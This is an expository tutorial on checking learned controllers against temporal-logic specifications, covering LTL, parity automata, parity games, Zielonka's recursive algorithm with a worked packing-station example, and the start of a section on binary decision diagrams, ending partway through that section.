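# Checking learned controllers against temporal specifications with Zielonka's algorithm on symbolic parity games

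## What does it mean for a learned controller to meet a temporal specification?

Formal verification tries to prove that a system behaves as its specification requires. When the specification concerns behaviour over time, such as "the machine never breaks" or "every order eventually gets packed", we can check it by solving a parity game. In this game, two players move along a graph forever, one trying to satisfy the specification and the other trying to violate it. Zielonka's algorithm, a recursive procedure that grew out of work by Robert McNaughton and Wiesław Zielonka in the 1990s, finds which player can force a win from each state. Programs can run it on whole sets of states at once if they store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a Boolean function.

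Researchers developed game-based methods for circuits, protocols and hand-written programs. Machine learning now also produces controllers for robots, vehicles and energy systems, and nobody wrote down the rule such a controller follows. Whether game-based methods apply to these controllers depends first on what one wants to prove.

### Controller, environment and closed loop

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained rule that picks an action based on what it observes. The rule is usually a deep neural network that takes sensor readings as input and outputs scores for the possible actions. The environment is everything outside the controller that can change. Each action changes the environment, which changes what the controller observes next. The fixed controller and the environment, interacting in this way, form the closed loop.

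A small packing station, for example, is idle until an order arrives. The controller then sends the order down a fast lane or a slow lane. The slow lane always delivers, and the station becomes idle again. The fast lane either delivers or jams. After a jam, the controller can clear the lane, which returns the order to the queue, or force the mechanism, which permanently breaks the station. The controller chooses the lane and how to handle a jam, while the environment determines arrivals and jams.

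*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) brings a wide range of methods under the requirement that, for every starting state in a given set, every trajectory the controller generates in its environment must satisfy the specification. Because the requirement covers every trajectory, it treats the environment as an opponent, and any possible sequence of jams counts against the controller, however unlikely. One can also assign probabilities to the environment's behavior and ask how likely a violation is, but this requires probability values that the adversarial reading does not need.

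Much of the existing work on neural networks checks properties narrower than temporal specifications. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise from multi-step verification. Its example of a step-wise check involves a robot with a distance sensor that can move forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the forward action must not get the highest score for any sensor reading within a small distance of the nominal one. This check concerns a single evaluation of the network, and existing network verifiers can handle it without a model of the environment. Passing it does not guarantee long-run safety, because a policy that is robust at each step can still cause a collision as errors compound. The survey's comparison of tools marks only three entries as multi-step. Temporal specifications fall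 into this less developed category because whether they hold depends on whole trajectories.

### Safety and liveness

The idea of specifying programs by their behaviour over time goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Until then, most work on correctness had dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli pointed to operating systems, for which stopping is abnormal, and proposed two concepts to cover them. Invariance means that a property holds throughout the execution. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when a system grants every request it receives.

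In modern terms, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. Alpern and Schneider defined both formally in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A run here is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of runs.

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
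- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in *P*.

For the packing station, "never broken" is a safety property, because any violation happens at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. "Idle infinitely often" is a liveness property. A log of a thousand steps without an idle moment doesn't show a violation, since the station could become idle at step 1,001. It remains a liveness property even though a broken station never becomes idle again, because the definition covers all sequences of states, including ones the station cannot physically produce. With a deadline, as in "idle at least once in every thousand steps", it becomes a safety property, because a finite log can show a violation. Pnueli set such quantitative questions aside.

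Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. Given a property *P*, let *S* be the set of runs whose every finite prefix can be extended to a run in *P*. This is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. Let *L* consist of *P* and all runs outside *S*. A run in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in *L*; if the sequence has no continuation in *P*, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*. For the station, if *P* is "never broken, and idle infinitely often", then *S* is "never broken" and *L* is "broken at some point, or idle infinitely often". This *L* is slightly weaker than the "idle infinitely often" one would write by hand, but its intersection with *S* is the same.

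Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. As Alpern and Schneider note, a safety proof uses an invariance argument, which shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A liveness proof uses a well-foundedness argument, which takes a quantity that cannot decrease forever and shows that it keeps decreasing until the good thing happens. Testing can reveal a safety violation in a single run, but a finite log is enough to establish a liveness violation only if we also know that the system can go on in the same way forever.

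### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual notation for such requirements. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, simple facts that are true or false in each state, such as *idle* or *broken*. The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine them, and four further operators refer to time. At a given moment of a run:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step later;
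- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later moment;
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later moment;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that.

The operators can be nested, and their order affects the meaning. GF *idle* means that at every moment an idle moment still lies ahead, so the station is idle infinitely often. FG *idle* means that from some moment on the station is always idle. In his lecture course *Software Science*, van Dijk (2019) lists a handful of patterns that cover most formulas people write in practice, including invariance (G φ), recurrence (GF φ), stability (FG φ) and response (G(φ ⇒ F ψ)), and notes that temporal operators are typically nested at most two deep. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference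 room while that room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The formula is a conjunction of two recurrence parts, a safety part and an F part.

LTL formulas describe single runs, so LTL cannot express "whatever happens, a reset remains possible," which is about the alternatives that branch off from a run. Branching-time logics such as CTL can express this property.

The specification for the packing station is

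G ¬*broken* ∧ GF *idle*,

never broken, and idle infinitely often. The second half may look like an odd thing to want from a packing station. What one wants is presumably the response property that every waiting order is eventually dealt with, G(*order waiting* ⇒ F *idle*). On this station the two come to the same thing as long as nothing breaks. The station leaves the idle state only when an order arrives, so if every arrival leads back to idle, the idle state recurs forever, and the converse is immediate.

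### From formula to parity automaton

A formula is hard to compute with directly, so the standard method turns it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one label at a time. Each label is the set of atomic propositions true at one state of the run. Since a run never ends, acceptance cannot depend on a last state. A Büchi automaton, the simplest kind, accepts a run if the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. For the office robot's two recurrence requirements, Manganaris and colleagues draw a Büchi automaton with three states. It completes a cycle each time the robot has visited both offices, and it accepts if there are infinitely many cycles.

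That automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the label it reads determine its next state. However, deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL property. One example is FG *a*, "from some point on, always *a*". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs with this property. If it kept reading labels with *a*, it would eventually pass an accepting state. If it then read one label without *a*, followed by more labels with *a*, it would eventually pass an accepting state again. Repeating this forever produces a run that the automaton accepts, even though the run violates FG *a* because it contains infinitely many labels without *a*.

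Nondeterministic Büchi automata, which may have several next states for the same label and accept if some sequence of choices succeeds, cover all of LTL. For FG *a*, the automaton stays in its first state and at some point jumps to a second state that allows only *a*. The right time to jump depends on the future, which the opponent partly controls in a game. If the environment can interrupt *a* exactly once, whenever it likes, every run satisfies FG *a*. But a player who had to choose when to jump during play would still lose, because the environment could wait until after the jump to interrupt *a*. This is why *Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis* (2019) remarks that determinism ensures a well-defined game.

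Parity automata can be deterministic without losing expressive power. Each state has a natural number, its priority, and the automaton accepts a run if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Two states suffice for FG *a*. The automaton moves to a state of priority 2 after reading *a* and to a state of priority 3 after reading anything else. It accepts if it eventually reads only *a*, because then only 2 recurs, and otherwise it rejects because 3 recurs. Büchi acceptance is the special case with priorities 1 and 2. Some works use the lowest recurring priority instead. Replacing each priority *p* by 2*d* − *p*, where *d* is the largest priority, converts one convention into the other (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, *Games on Graphs*).

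A deterministic automaton can be far larger than the formula it represents. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes the classical route, which first translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton that can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making that automaton deterministic, for instance by Shmuel Safra's construction, can add a second exponential increase. The result can have on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states for a formula of length *n*, an expression that already exceeds four billion when *n* = 5. According to *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), the blow-up in both steps is unavoidable in general, and deciding whether any controller can meet a given LTL formula is complete for doubly exponential time.

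The newer construction in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) shows where the second exponential comes from. It starts from a Büchi automaton that is nondeterministic only at first. All the accepting transitions lie in a deterministic part that the automaton never leaves. Because runs can enter this part at different moments, the parity automaton has to track several at once. Each of its states consists of the set of Büchi states the original automaton could be in outside the deterministic part, plus a ranked list of Büchi states inside it. When the run at rank *i* takes an accepting transition, the parity automaton emits the even number 2*i*. When that run merges with a better-ranked one, it emits 2*i* − 1. The parity automaton accepts if the lowest number it emits infinitely often is even, so merges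 that keep recurring at rank *i* override the accepting transitions there. An accepting run of the original automaton eventually settles at a fixed rank and keeps producing that rank's even number. The second exponential comes from the number of possible ranked lists, which is 16 for three states and 9,864,101 for ten.

Few formulas come near the worst case, and short patterns like those in van Dijk's list have small automata. Still, the translation is a weak point of the method in practice. *Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis* identifies constructing the game, rather than solving it, as the bottleneck, and *From Muller to Parity and Rabin Automata* (2023) calls translating the formula into a deterministic parity automaton the limiting factor. The leading tools now first build automata with more general acceptance conditions, then convert these to parity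 automata.

The automaton for the packing station needs three states. It goes to a state of priority 2 when it reads *idle* and to a state of priority 1 when it reads a label with neither *idle* nor *broken*. When it reads *broken*, it goes to a state of priority 3 and stays there.

### Parity games

The product of the system and the automaton runs the two side by side. Each state of the product is a pair (*v*, *q*), where *v* is a state of the system and *q* is a state of the automaton. When the system moves from *v* to *v′*, the automaton reads the label of *v′* and changes state accordingly. The pair has the same priority as *q*, and *v* determines which player chooses the next move. The product has at most as many states as the number of system states times the number of automaton states, which becomes a serious problem when the system is large.

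The product is a parity game. In full, a parity game consists of a finite set of states, a set of moves between them such that every state has at least one successor, an owner for each state, and a priority for each state. The owners are the two players, Even and Odd. Even plays for the specification and so stands for the controller; Odd plays against it and stands for the environment. A play starts at some state, the owner of the current state picks a successor, and this continues forever. Even wins the play if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even, and otherwise Odd wins. (Bertrand and colleagues name the players Eve and Adam and put the priorities on the moves. Moving them from states to moves is trivial, and the reverse costs some extra states.)

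A strategy for a player prescribes a move whenever that player has to choose, and the move may depend on the whole play so far. The strategy is winning from a state if the player wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy. The states from which Even has a winning strategy form Even's winning region, and likewise for Odd. The two regions cannot overlap, because from a shared state the two winning strategies, played against each other, would produce a play that both players win.

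It is far less obvious that the regions together cover every state. In rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time, neither player has a winning strategy. In a parity game, one player has a winning strategy from every state, and that strategy can be positional, meaning that it depends only on the current state and not on the history. Bertrand and colleagues prove this theorem, called positional determinacy, along with the recursive algorithm. It states that each player has a single positional strategy that wins from every state in that player's winning region. A strategy that depends on the history could require an infinitely large table, but a positional strategy needs only one chosen move per state. There are only finitely many positional strategies, so a parity game can be solved in finite time, though it may take long.

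Other winning conditions lack this property. Bertrand and colleagues give a game with one state and two loops, in which the player has to take both loops infinitely often. A positional strategy fails because it takes the same loop every time, but one bit of memory is enough to alternate. The office robot has the same problem in a corridor between its two offices, because which way it should turn depends on which office it visited last, and its position does not contain that information. In the product, the automaton's state supplies this information, so a positional strategy there is a controller with a small memory in the original system. The automaton determines how much memory is enough. A learned controller that reacts only to its current observation may therefore be unable to meet a specification that a controller with a few bits of memory would meet.

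Tools for reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from specifications, use positional determinacy. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017) describes how one of them, ltlsynt, translates an LTL formula into a parity game and solves it with either Zielonka's algorithm or one alternative. If the controller's side wins, the tool deletes moves until every state on that side has exactly one left, and what remains is the controller.

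### The packing station as a parity game

The product of the station with its three-state automaton has 18 pairs of states, but only six can occur because the station's current state determines the automaton's state. The automaton is in state 2 if the station is idle, state 3 if it is broken, and state 1 otherwise. The priorities can therefore be assigned directly to the station's states.

| State | Situation | Owner | Priority | Successors |
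|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | idle | Odd | 2 | v0, v1 |
| v1 | order waiting | Even | 1 | v2, v5 |
| v2 | fast lane | Odd | 1 | v0, v3 |
| v3 | jammed | Even | 1 | v1, v4 |
| v4 | broken | either | 3 | v4 |
| v5 | slow lane | Odd | 1 | v0 |

The owner of v4 makes no difference, as it offers no choice.

Even wins a play exactly when the play satisfies "never broken, and idle infinitely often". If the play reaches v4, it stays there, so the highest priority that recurs is 3 and Odd wins. The specification also fails, because the station is broken. If the play never reaches v4, it has only priorities 1 and 2. The highest priority that recurs is 2 if the play visits v0 infinitely often, so Even wins. Otherwise it is 1, and Odd wins.

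The argument for v4 depends on the station staying broken. If there were a repair move from v4 back to v0, a priority of 3 on v4 would encode "broken only finitely often", which is much weaker than "never broken". To enforce "never broken", the automaton would have to record the breakage, and the product would need extra states for a station that is working again but has broken before. Parity games encode safety requirements this way, using a state of odd priority with no way out.

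Temporal logic is not the only road to these games. The modal mu-calculus is a logic whose formulas denote sets of states and which builds them up with fixpoints. Write □*X* for the set of states all of whose successors lie in *X*. The greatest fixpoint ν*X*.(*p* ∧ □*X*) starts with all states and keeps removing those that violate *p* or have a successor already removed. The states left over are those from which *p* always holds. The least fixpoint μ*X*.□*X* starts with nothing and keeps adding states whose successors are all in the set already, which yields the states from which no infinite path leads. Nesting the two kinds gives recurrence. With the controller fixed, the states from which the station meets its specification are

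ν*X*. μ*Y*. (¬*broken* ∧ ((*idle* ∧ □*X*) ∨ □*Y*)).

The inner fixpoint requires an idle moment after finitely many steps, and the outer one requires this to happen again and again, forever. Such a formula can be checked by solving a game whose positions are pairs of a state and a subformula. Even chooses at each "or", and Odd chooses at each "and" and picks the successor at each □. When the play reaches a variable, it returns to the fixpoint that introduced it. Greatest fixpoints get even priorities, least fixpoints get odd ones, and outer fixpoints get higher priorities than the inner ones that depend on them. Here *X* gets 2 and *Y* gets 1, the same two priorities as on the working station. Van Dijk describes checking mu-calculus formulas and solving parity games as equivalent up to polynomial-time translation, so a good algorithm for either problem can be used for the other.

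### Two controllers to check

Suppose training has produced two controllers for the station. Controller A always takes the fast lane, moving from v1 to v2, while controller B always takes the slow lane, moving from v1 to v5. Both clear every jam by moving from v3 to v1. A reward for quick packing might well lead to something like A, and a heavy penalty for jams to something like B.

A and B are both positional strategies for Even, which Bertrand and colleagues also call policies. Even has four such strategies, and the other two force a jammed lane. Solving the game determines whether any controller can guarantee the specification from v0. To check A or B alone, we fix the controller and delete the moves it never makes. This leaves v1 and v3 with one successor each, so only Odd still has choices. A meets the specification from v0 if and only if the highest recurring priority is even on every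 infinite path from v0 in the remaining graph. The same test applies to B, and Bertrand and colleagues state it for every positional strategy.

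## How does Zielonka's algorithm decide who wins a parity game?

Zielonka's algorithm breaks a parity game into smaller games, solves those in the same way, and combines the results, so it does not have to enumerate strategies. Testing each of Even's positional strategies would also solve the packing station's game, which has only four. But each further state where Even has two moves doubles the number of strategies, and fifty such states give more than a quadrillion.

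Bertrand and colleagues trace the approach to McNaughton, who in a 1965 technical report treated building a system from its specification as a game between the system and its environment. Landweber found an error in the proof, and McNaughton let him publish the complete solution. In 1993 McNaughton introduced a recursive method for Muller games, where every state has a colour and the winner depends on which set of colours recurs forever. The method removes one colour, solves the remaining game, and repeats this for each other colour.

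Zielonka applied the same approach to parity games in 1998 and showed that it also proves positional determinacy. In a parity game, removing the highest priority is enough, so one smaller game replaces many. His paper introduced the terms "attractor" and "subgame", which every description of the algorithm now uses. Bertrand and colleagues consider "McNaughton–Zielonka algorithm" more accurate, though "Zielonka's algorithm" is common.

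### Attractors

Let *P* be one of the players, *Q* the other, and *U* a set of states. *P*'s attractor to *U* is the set of states from which *P* can force the play to reach *U*, whatever *Q* does. We compute it backwards from *U*, in rounds. Round 0 gives *U* itself. Each later round adds

- every state of *P* that has at least one successor in the set so far, and
- every state of *Q* whose successors all lie in the set so far.

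The computation stops when a round adds nothing, which happens after at most as many rounds as there are states.

On the packing station, Even's attractor to {v0}, the idle state, grows by one state per round:

| Round | New state | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v0 (idle) | Odd | it is the target |
| 1 | v5 (slow lane) | Odd | its only move leads to v0 |
| 2 | v1 (order waiting) | Even | Even can move to v5 |
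| 3 | v3 (jammed) | Even | Even can move to v1 |
| 4 | v2 (fast lane) | Odd | both its moves, to v0 and v3, lead into the set |

The algorithm never adds the broken state v4 to the set, because v4's only move leads back to itself. It adds the fast lane, v2, last, even though v2 has a move straight to v0. Odd chooses the move at v2 and can pick the jam, v3, instead, so the algorithm can add v2 only after v3.

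A state's rank is the round in which it joins the attractor. From a state of rank *k*, *P* can reach *U* within *k* moves by always moving to a successor of lower rank. *Q* cannot prevent this, because all of *Q*'s moves from such a state also lower the rank. *P* therefore has a positional strategy for reaching *U*, called the attractor strategy. *Q* also has a positional strategy for avoiding *U* from every state outside the attractor. Each of *Q*'s states there has a successor outside the attractor, because otherwise the state would have joined, and *Q* always moves to such a successor.

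A program that scans the whole graph in every round can take quadratic time. Bertrand and colleagues describe a faster version that handles each move only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of moves in the graph. When a state joins the attractor, the program checks the moves that lead into it. If a move comes from a state of *P*, that state joins at once. If it comes from a state of *Q*, the program adds one to that state's counter, and the state joins when the counter equals the number of moves out of that state. In the example, the counter for v2 goes to one when v0 joins and to two when v3 joins.

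The attractor guarantees only that the play reaches *U*, and the play may leave afterwards. Keiren states in the lecture slides *The Recursive Algorithm for Parity games* that the opponent cannot escape from an attractor. This is true until the play reaches *U*, but the states of *U* belong to the attractor even if their successors lie outside it. For instance, Odd's attractor to {v3} is {v2, v3}. Odd can force a jam from the fast lane, but Even can then move to v1, which is outside the attractor.

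### What remains after removing an attractor

Removing arbitrary states from a game can leave other states without a move. If we delete only v0 from the packing station, v5 has no successor left and a play that reaches it cannot continue. Removing an attractor never causes this problem. Let *A* be an attractor of *P* in a game *G*. If all successors of a state were in *A*, that state would also be in *A*, whichever player owned it. So every state outside *A* keeps at least one successor outside *A*, and the states outside *A* form a subgame, which we write *G* \ *A*.

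The two players are in different positions in this subgame. *P* cannot leave it, because a state of *P* with a move into *A* would belong to *A*. *Q* can always stay in it, but may also have moves that lead into *A*. This has two consequences:

- If *Q* wins from a state in *G* \ *A*, then *Q* also wins from that state in *G*, with the same strategy, since *P* has no way out.
- If *P* wins from a state in *G* \ *A*, the strategy may fail in *G*, because *Q* may be able to leave.

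The correctness proof uses both facts several times, with the players sometimes in swapped roles.

### The algorithm

The procedure below follows Keiren's slides, adapted to the convention that the highest recurring priority decides the winner. It takes a parity game and returns Even's and Odd's winning regions. Attr(*P*, *U*, *G*) is *P*'s attractor to *U* in *G*.

```
Solve(G):
    if G has no states:
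        return (∅, ∅)

    d ← highest priority in G
    P ← Even if d is even, otherwise Odd
    Q ← the other player
    U ← all states of G with priority d
    A ← Attr(P, U, G)
    (X_Even, X_Odd) ← Solve(G \ A)            first call

    if X_Q = ∅:
        W_P ← all states of G
        W_Q ← ∅
    else:
        B ← Attr(Q, X_Q, G)
        (Y_Even, Y_Odd) ← Solve(G \ B)        second call
        W_P ← Y_P
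        W_Q ← B ∪ Y_Q

    return (W_Even, W_Odd)
```

Player *P* wins any play that visits *U* infinitely often, because *d* is the highest priority in the game and favours *P*. To win, *Q* must eventually keep the play away from *U*, which is possible only outside *A*. The first call therefore computes where *Q* can win in the part of the game outside *A*. If *Q* cannot win anywhere in that part, *P* wins from every state in the whole game. Otherwise *Q* wins from *X_Q* and from every state where *Q* can force the play into *X_Q*. The algorithm removes all these states and solves what is left.

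Both calls receive a smaller game, because *A* contains at least one state of priority *d* and *B* contains at least one state of *X_Q*. The recursion therefore ends, but each call can trigger two more, so the number of calls can grow exponentially.

*A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues, 2022) describes the same algorithm with a loop in place of the second call. The loop removes regions where *Q* wins until it finds no more, and *P* wins whatever is left. Only the first call then adds to the recursion depth, and it always removes the highest priority, so the depth is at most the number of priorities.

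### Solving the packing station

The highest priority in the station's game is 3, which favours Odd, and only v4 has it. Odd's attractor to {v4} is just {v4}, because the only other state with a move to v4 is v3, which belongs to Even. From v3, Even can clear the jam and move to v1 instead.

The first call therefore receives the five states v0, v1, v2, v3 and v5. This subgame no longer includes the move that forces the jammed lane, so v3 can only move to v1. The highest priority is now 2, which favours Even, and only v0 has it. Even's attractor to {v0} grows as in the table above, because it did not depend on the missing move, and it covers all five states. The next call therefore receives no states and returns two empty sets. Since Odd's set is empty, Even wins all five states of the subgame.

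In the full game, the highest priority favours Odd, and Even has won five states in the first call. The algorithm computes Even's attractor to these five states, which adds no states because v4 has no move to any of them. The second call receives only v4, with its loop of priority 3, and Odd wins there.

Even therefore wins from v0, v1, v2, v3 and v5, and Odd wins from v4. The station starts idle, in v0, so some controller can guarantee the specification however many jams the environment causes.

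A small change to the station shows why the algorithm must sometimes take back states that first looked good for *P*. Suppose that a power cut can strike while the station is idle and switch it off for good. We add a state v6 (off) with priority 1 and a loop, and a move from v0 to v6. The algorithm removes v4 as before and solves the other six states. Even's attractor to {v0} still consists of v0, v1, v2, v3 and v5, but v6 now remains outside it, and Odd wins there. The algorithm then computes Odd's attractor to {v6}:

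1. v0 joins, because Odd can choose the power cut.
2. v2 and v5 join, because Odd can move from each of them to v0.
3. v1 joins, because both its moves lead to v2 or v5.
4. v3 joins, because its only move in this subgame leads to v1.

Odd's attractor contains every state in Even's attractor. Even can still force the station to become idle from any working state, but cannot force this to happen infinitely often, because Odd can cut the power the first time the station becomes idle. Even has no winning states in the subgame, so Odd wins from every state in the whole game, including v0.

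### Why the result is correct

The proof is by induction on the number of states. For a game *G*, we assume that both recursive calls return the correct winning regions of their smaller games, and that each player has one positional strategy that wins from every state in that player's region. An empty game satisfies this trivially. Throughout the proof, we can ignore any finite beginning of a play because the winner depends only on the priorities that occur infinitely often.

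**Q wins nothing in the first call.** By assumption, *P* has a positional strategy that wins *G* \ *A* from every state. In *G*, let *P* follow that strategy outside *A*, follow the attractor strategy in *A* until the play reaches *U*, and make any move at all from a state in *U*. *Q* may now move from *G* \ *A* into *A*, so there are two kinds of play:

- The play visits *A* infinitely often. Each visit leads to *U*, so priority *d* recurs. No priority in the game is higher, and *d* favours *P*, so *P* wins.
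- The play visits *A* only finitely often. From some point on it stays in *G* \ *A*, where *P* follows a winning strategy, so *P* wins again.

Hence *P* wins from every state of *G*.

Lehtinen and colleagues prove an equivalent fact, that if *Q* can win from some state in *G*, then *Q* can also win from some state without ever visiting *U*. If *Q* has a winning strategy, some play that follows it must reach a state after which no continuation that follows the strategy visits *U*. Otherwise, one could keep extending a play so that it visits *U* infinitely often. Priority *d* would then recur forever, and *Q* would lose despite following a winning strategy. From the state where visits to *U* have become impossible, *Q* wins within *G* \ *A*, so the first call will find it.

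**Q wins something in the first call.** The algorithm now divides *G* into *B*, *Y_Q* and *Y_P*.

*Q* wins from every state in *B*. *P* cannot leave *G* \ *A*, so *Q*'s winning strategy on *X_Q* still works in *G*. From the rest of *B*, *Q* first forces the play into *X_Q* and then follows that strategy.

*Q* also wins from every state in *Y_Q*. The second call gives *Q* a strategy that wins if the play stays in *G* \ *B*. In *G*, *P* may be able to move into *B*, but *Q* wins from there as well.

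*P* wins from every state in *Y_P*. The second call gives *P* a strategy that wins in *G* \ *B*. *B* is an attractor of *Q*, so no state of *Q* outside *B* has a move into *B*. *Q* therefore cannot leave *G* \ *B*, and *P*'s strategy also wins in *G*.

The algorithm can therefore remove *B* permanently. *P* gains nothing by entering *B*, and *Q* cannot force the play into *B* from outside. The second call cannot change the winner of any state in *B*.

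The final result does not use *X_P*, the part of the subgame that *P* won in the first call, because that call left out *A*. In the full game, *Q* may be able to move from *X_P* into *A*, and some of *A* may belong to *B*, as v0 did after the power cut. The second call determines who wins the states of *X_P* that are outside *B*.

The three sets cover all of *G*, and every state in them has a winner. The algorithm's correctness proof therefore also shows that parity games are positionally determined, provided that the strategies on these sets combine into one positional strategy for each player.

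### Reading off the strategies

They do fit together, because each piece covers a separate set of states. To return strategies along with the regions, the algorithm only has to record one move for each state at which the winner chooses:

- If *Q* wins nothing in the first call, *P* uses the moves from that call outside *A*, a move to a lower rank in *A* outside *U*, and an arbitrary move within *G* from states in *U*.
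- Otherwise, *Q* uses the moves from the first call in *X_Q*, a move to a lower rank in the rest of *B*, and the moves from the second call in *Y_Q*. *P* uses the moves from the second call in *Y_P*.

The arbitrary moves must stay within *G*, the game that the current call is solving. If *G* is a subgame of a larger game, a move that leaves *G* might lead to states where the opponent wins.

On the packing station, Even chooses only at v1 and v3. State v1, where an order is waiting, has rank 2, and Even moves from it to v5, the slow lane, which is its only successor of lower rank. The jammed state v3 has rank 3, and Even moves from it to v1. Controller B makes these same moves, so the solution also shows that B meets the specification from v0. The ranks also show that, under these moves, the station reaches idle from any working state in at most four steps. The longest route starts in the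 fast lane and passes through a jam and the slow lane.

The winning region alone does not determine which lane Even should take at v1. Both lanes stay inside it, because Even can still win from v2 by clearing any jam and taking the slow lane next time. But a controller that always chooses the fast lane can cycle through v1, v2 and v3 forever without the station ever being idle. To meet a liveness requirement, Even must also make progress, which it does by choosing moves that lower the rank.

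The algorithm returns one winning strategy, but others may exist, so a trained controller that makes different moves does not necessarily fail.

### Machine-checked proofs

*Positional Determinacy of Parity Games* (Dittmann, 2025) proves positional determinacy in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof builds on Zielonka's and covers infinite graphs and states without successors, which the algorithm above excludes. It also includes formal definitions of attractors and subgames, and lemmas about removing an attractor. The main argument, in the file *Theory PositionalDeterminacy*, is by induction on the number of different priorities. Induction on the number of states, as used above, would not work for infinite graphs.

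Dittmann proves a theorem about games, but the theorem does not imply that a particular procedure computes the winning regions. The same limit applies to *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2026), which checks a more general theorem by Donald Martin in another proof assistant. Martin's theorem covers a very broad class of infinite games, and Lehtinen and colleagues cite it for the result that, from each state of a parity game, one of the two players can win. Martin's theorem does not show that a positional strategy is enough.

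In *A Formal Proof of the Termination of Zielonka's Algorithm*, Abraham (2019) noted that the algorithm had several pen-and-paper proofs of correctness but no machine-checked one. Abraham completed a first part of such a proof in Isabelle/HOL, showing that the recursion always ends. The thesis does not cover the harder part, which is to show that the returned sets are the winning regions.

Users can work around this gap by checking each result separately. If a solver returns a positional strategy for each player, a second program can fix one strategy at a time and test whether the opponent can still win against it. Bertrand and colleagues point out that this test takes only polynomial time. If both strategies pass and the two winning regions together cover every state, the solution is correct, even if the solver has errors elsewhere.

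## How does the algorithm work on sets of states stored as decision diagrams?

Zielonka's algorithm works with sets of states, such as the states of highest priority, an attractor, and the states outside it. *A Comparison of BDD-Based Parity Game Solvers* (Sanchez, Wesselink and Willemse, 2018) estimates that a program that lists the members of these sets one by one runs out of memory at about 2²⁵ (34 million) states on a computer with 16 gigabytes. Symbolic programs instead describe each set by a Boolean function that is true only for its members, and carry out every step of the algorithm on these functions.

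### Binary decision diagrams

If *n* bits describe a state, a set of states is a Boolean function of *n* arguments, and its truth table has 2ⁿ rows. A binary decision diagram, or BDD, stores this function in a graph. Each inner node tests one bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. The leaves are 0 and 1. To check whether a state belongs to the set, a program starts at the root and follows the branches that match the state's bits. The state is in the set if the path ends at leaf 1.

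Lee and Akers had used such graphs earlier, but Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, added two restrictions that made them practical. Every path must test the bits in the same order, and the graph must contain no redundancy, meaning no node whose two branches lead to the same place and no two identical subgraphs. He proved that for a fixed order each function has exactly one such graph, and that this graph is the smallest. Two BDDs therefore represent the same set only if they match exactly, so a program can easily tell when a growing set has stopped growing. The empty set is always the single leaf 0.

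Union, intersection and complement of sets become "or", "and" and "not" on functions. To combine two BDDs, Bryant's procedure walks down both at once and stores the result for each pair of nodes, so it never handles a pair twice. The time is at most roughly proportional to the product of the two BDDs' numbers of nodes, regardless of how many states the sets contain. For example, the BDD for the set of all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of a hundred bits is the single leaf 1.

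A BDD can also be as large as the truth table, and the order of the bits often decides which it is. Bryant's example is the function

(*a*₁ ∧ *b*₁) ∨ (*a*₂ ∧ *b*₂) ∨ … ∨ (*a*ₙ ∧ *b*ₙ).

The BDD for (*a*₁ ∧ *b*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*a*ₙ ∧ *b*ₙ) has 2*n* + 2 nodes, including the leaves, if the variables are ordered *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂, *b*₂ and so on. It has 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes if all the *a*'s come before all the *b*'s. For *n* = 10, that is 22 nodes versus 2,048.

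The diagram's size depends on how much a machine would have to remember if it read the bits in order and output the result at the end. In the good order, it only has to remember whether the last *a* was 1, because the result is settled once both bits in a pair are 1. In the bad order, it must remember all *n* of the *a*'s until it reads the *b*'s. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations of *a*'s leaves a different function of the *b*'s, and each function needs its own node.

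Finding the best order is hard (Bryant gives it as coNP-complete), though he found that people who understand an application can usually pick a reasonable one. Some functions have no good order. For the product of two *n*-bit integers, at least one output bit needs 2 to the power *n*/8 nodes or more under every order. That bound is weak for small *n*, but in Bryant's experiments some outputs took more than 100,000 nodes beyond ten bits.

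### The packing station in three bits

The station has six states, so we can encode them with three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. We write each state's number in binary, from 000 for v0 to 101 for v5. The codes 110 and 111 are unused. We assign v4 to player Odd.

| Set | Members | Function |
|---|---|---|
| *V*, all states | v0 to v5 | ¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* |
| Even's states | v1, v3 | ¬*a* ∧ *c* |
| Odd's states | v0, v2, v4, v5 | (¬*a* ∧ ¬*c*) ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) |
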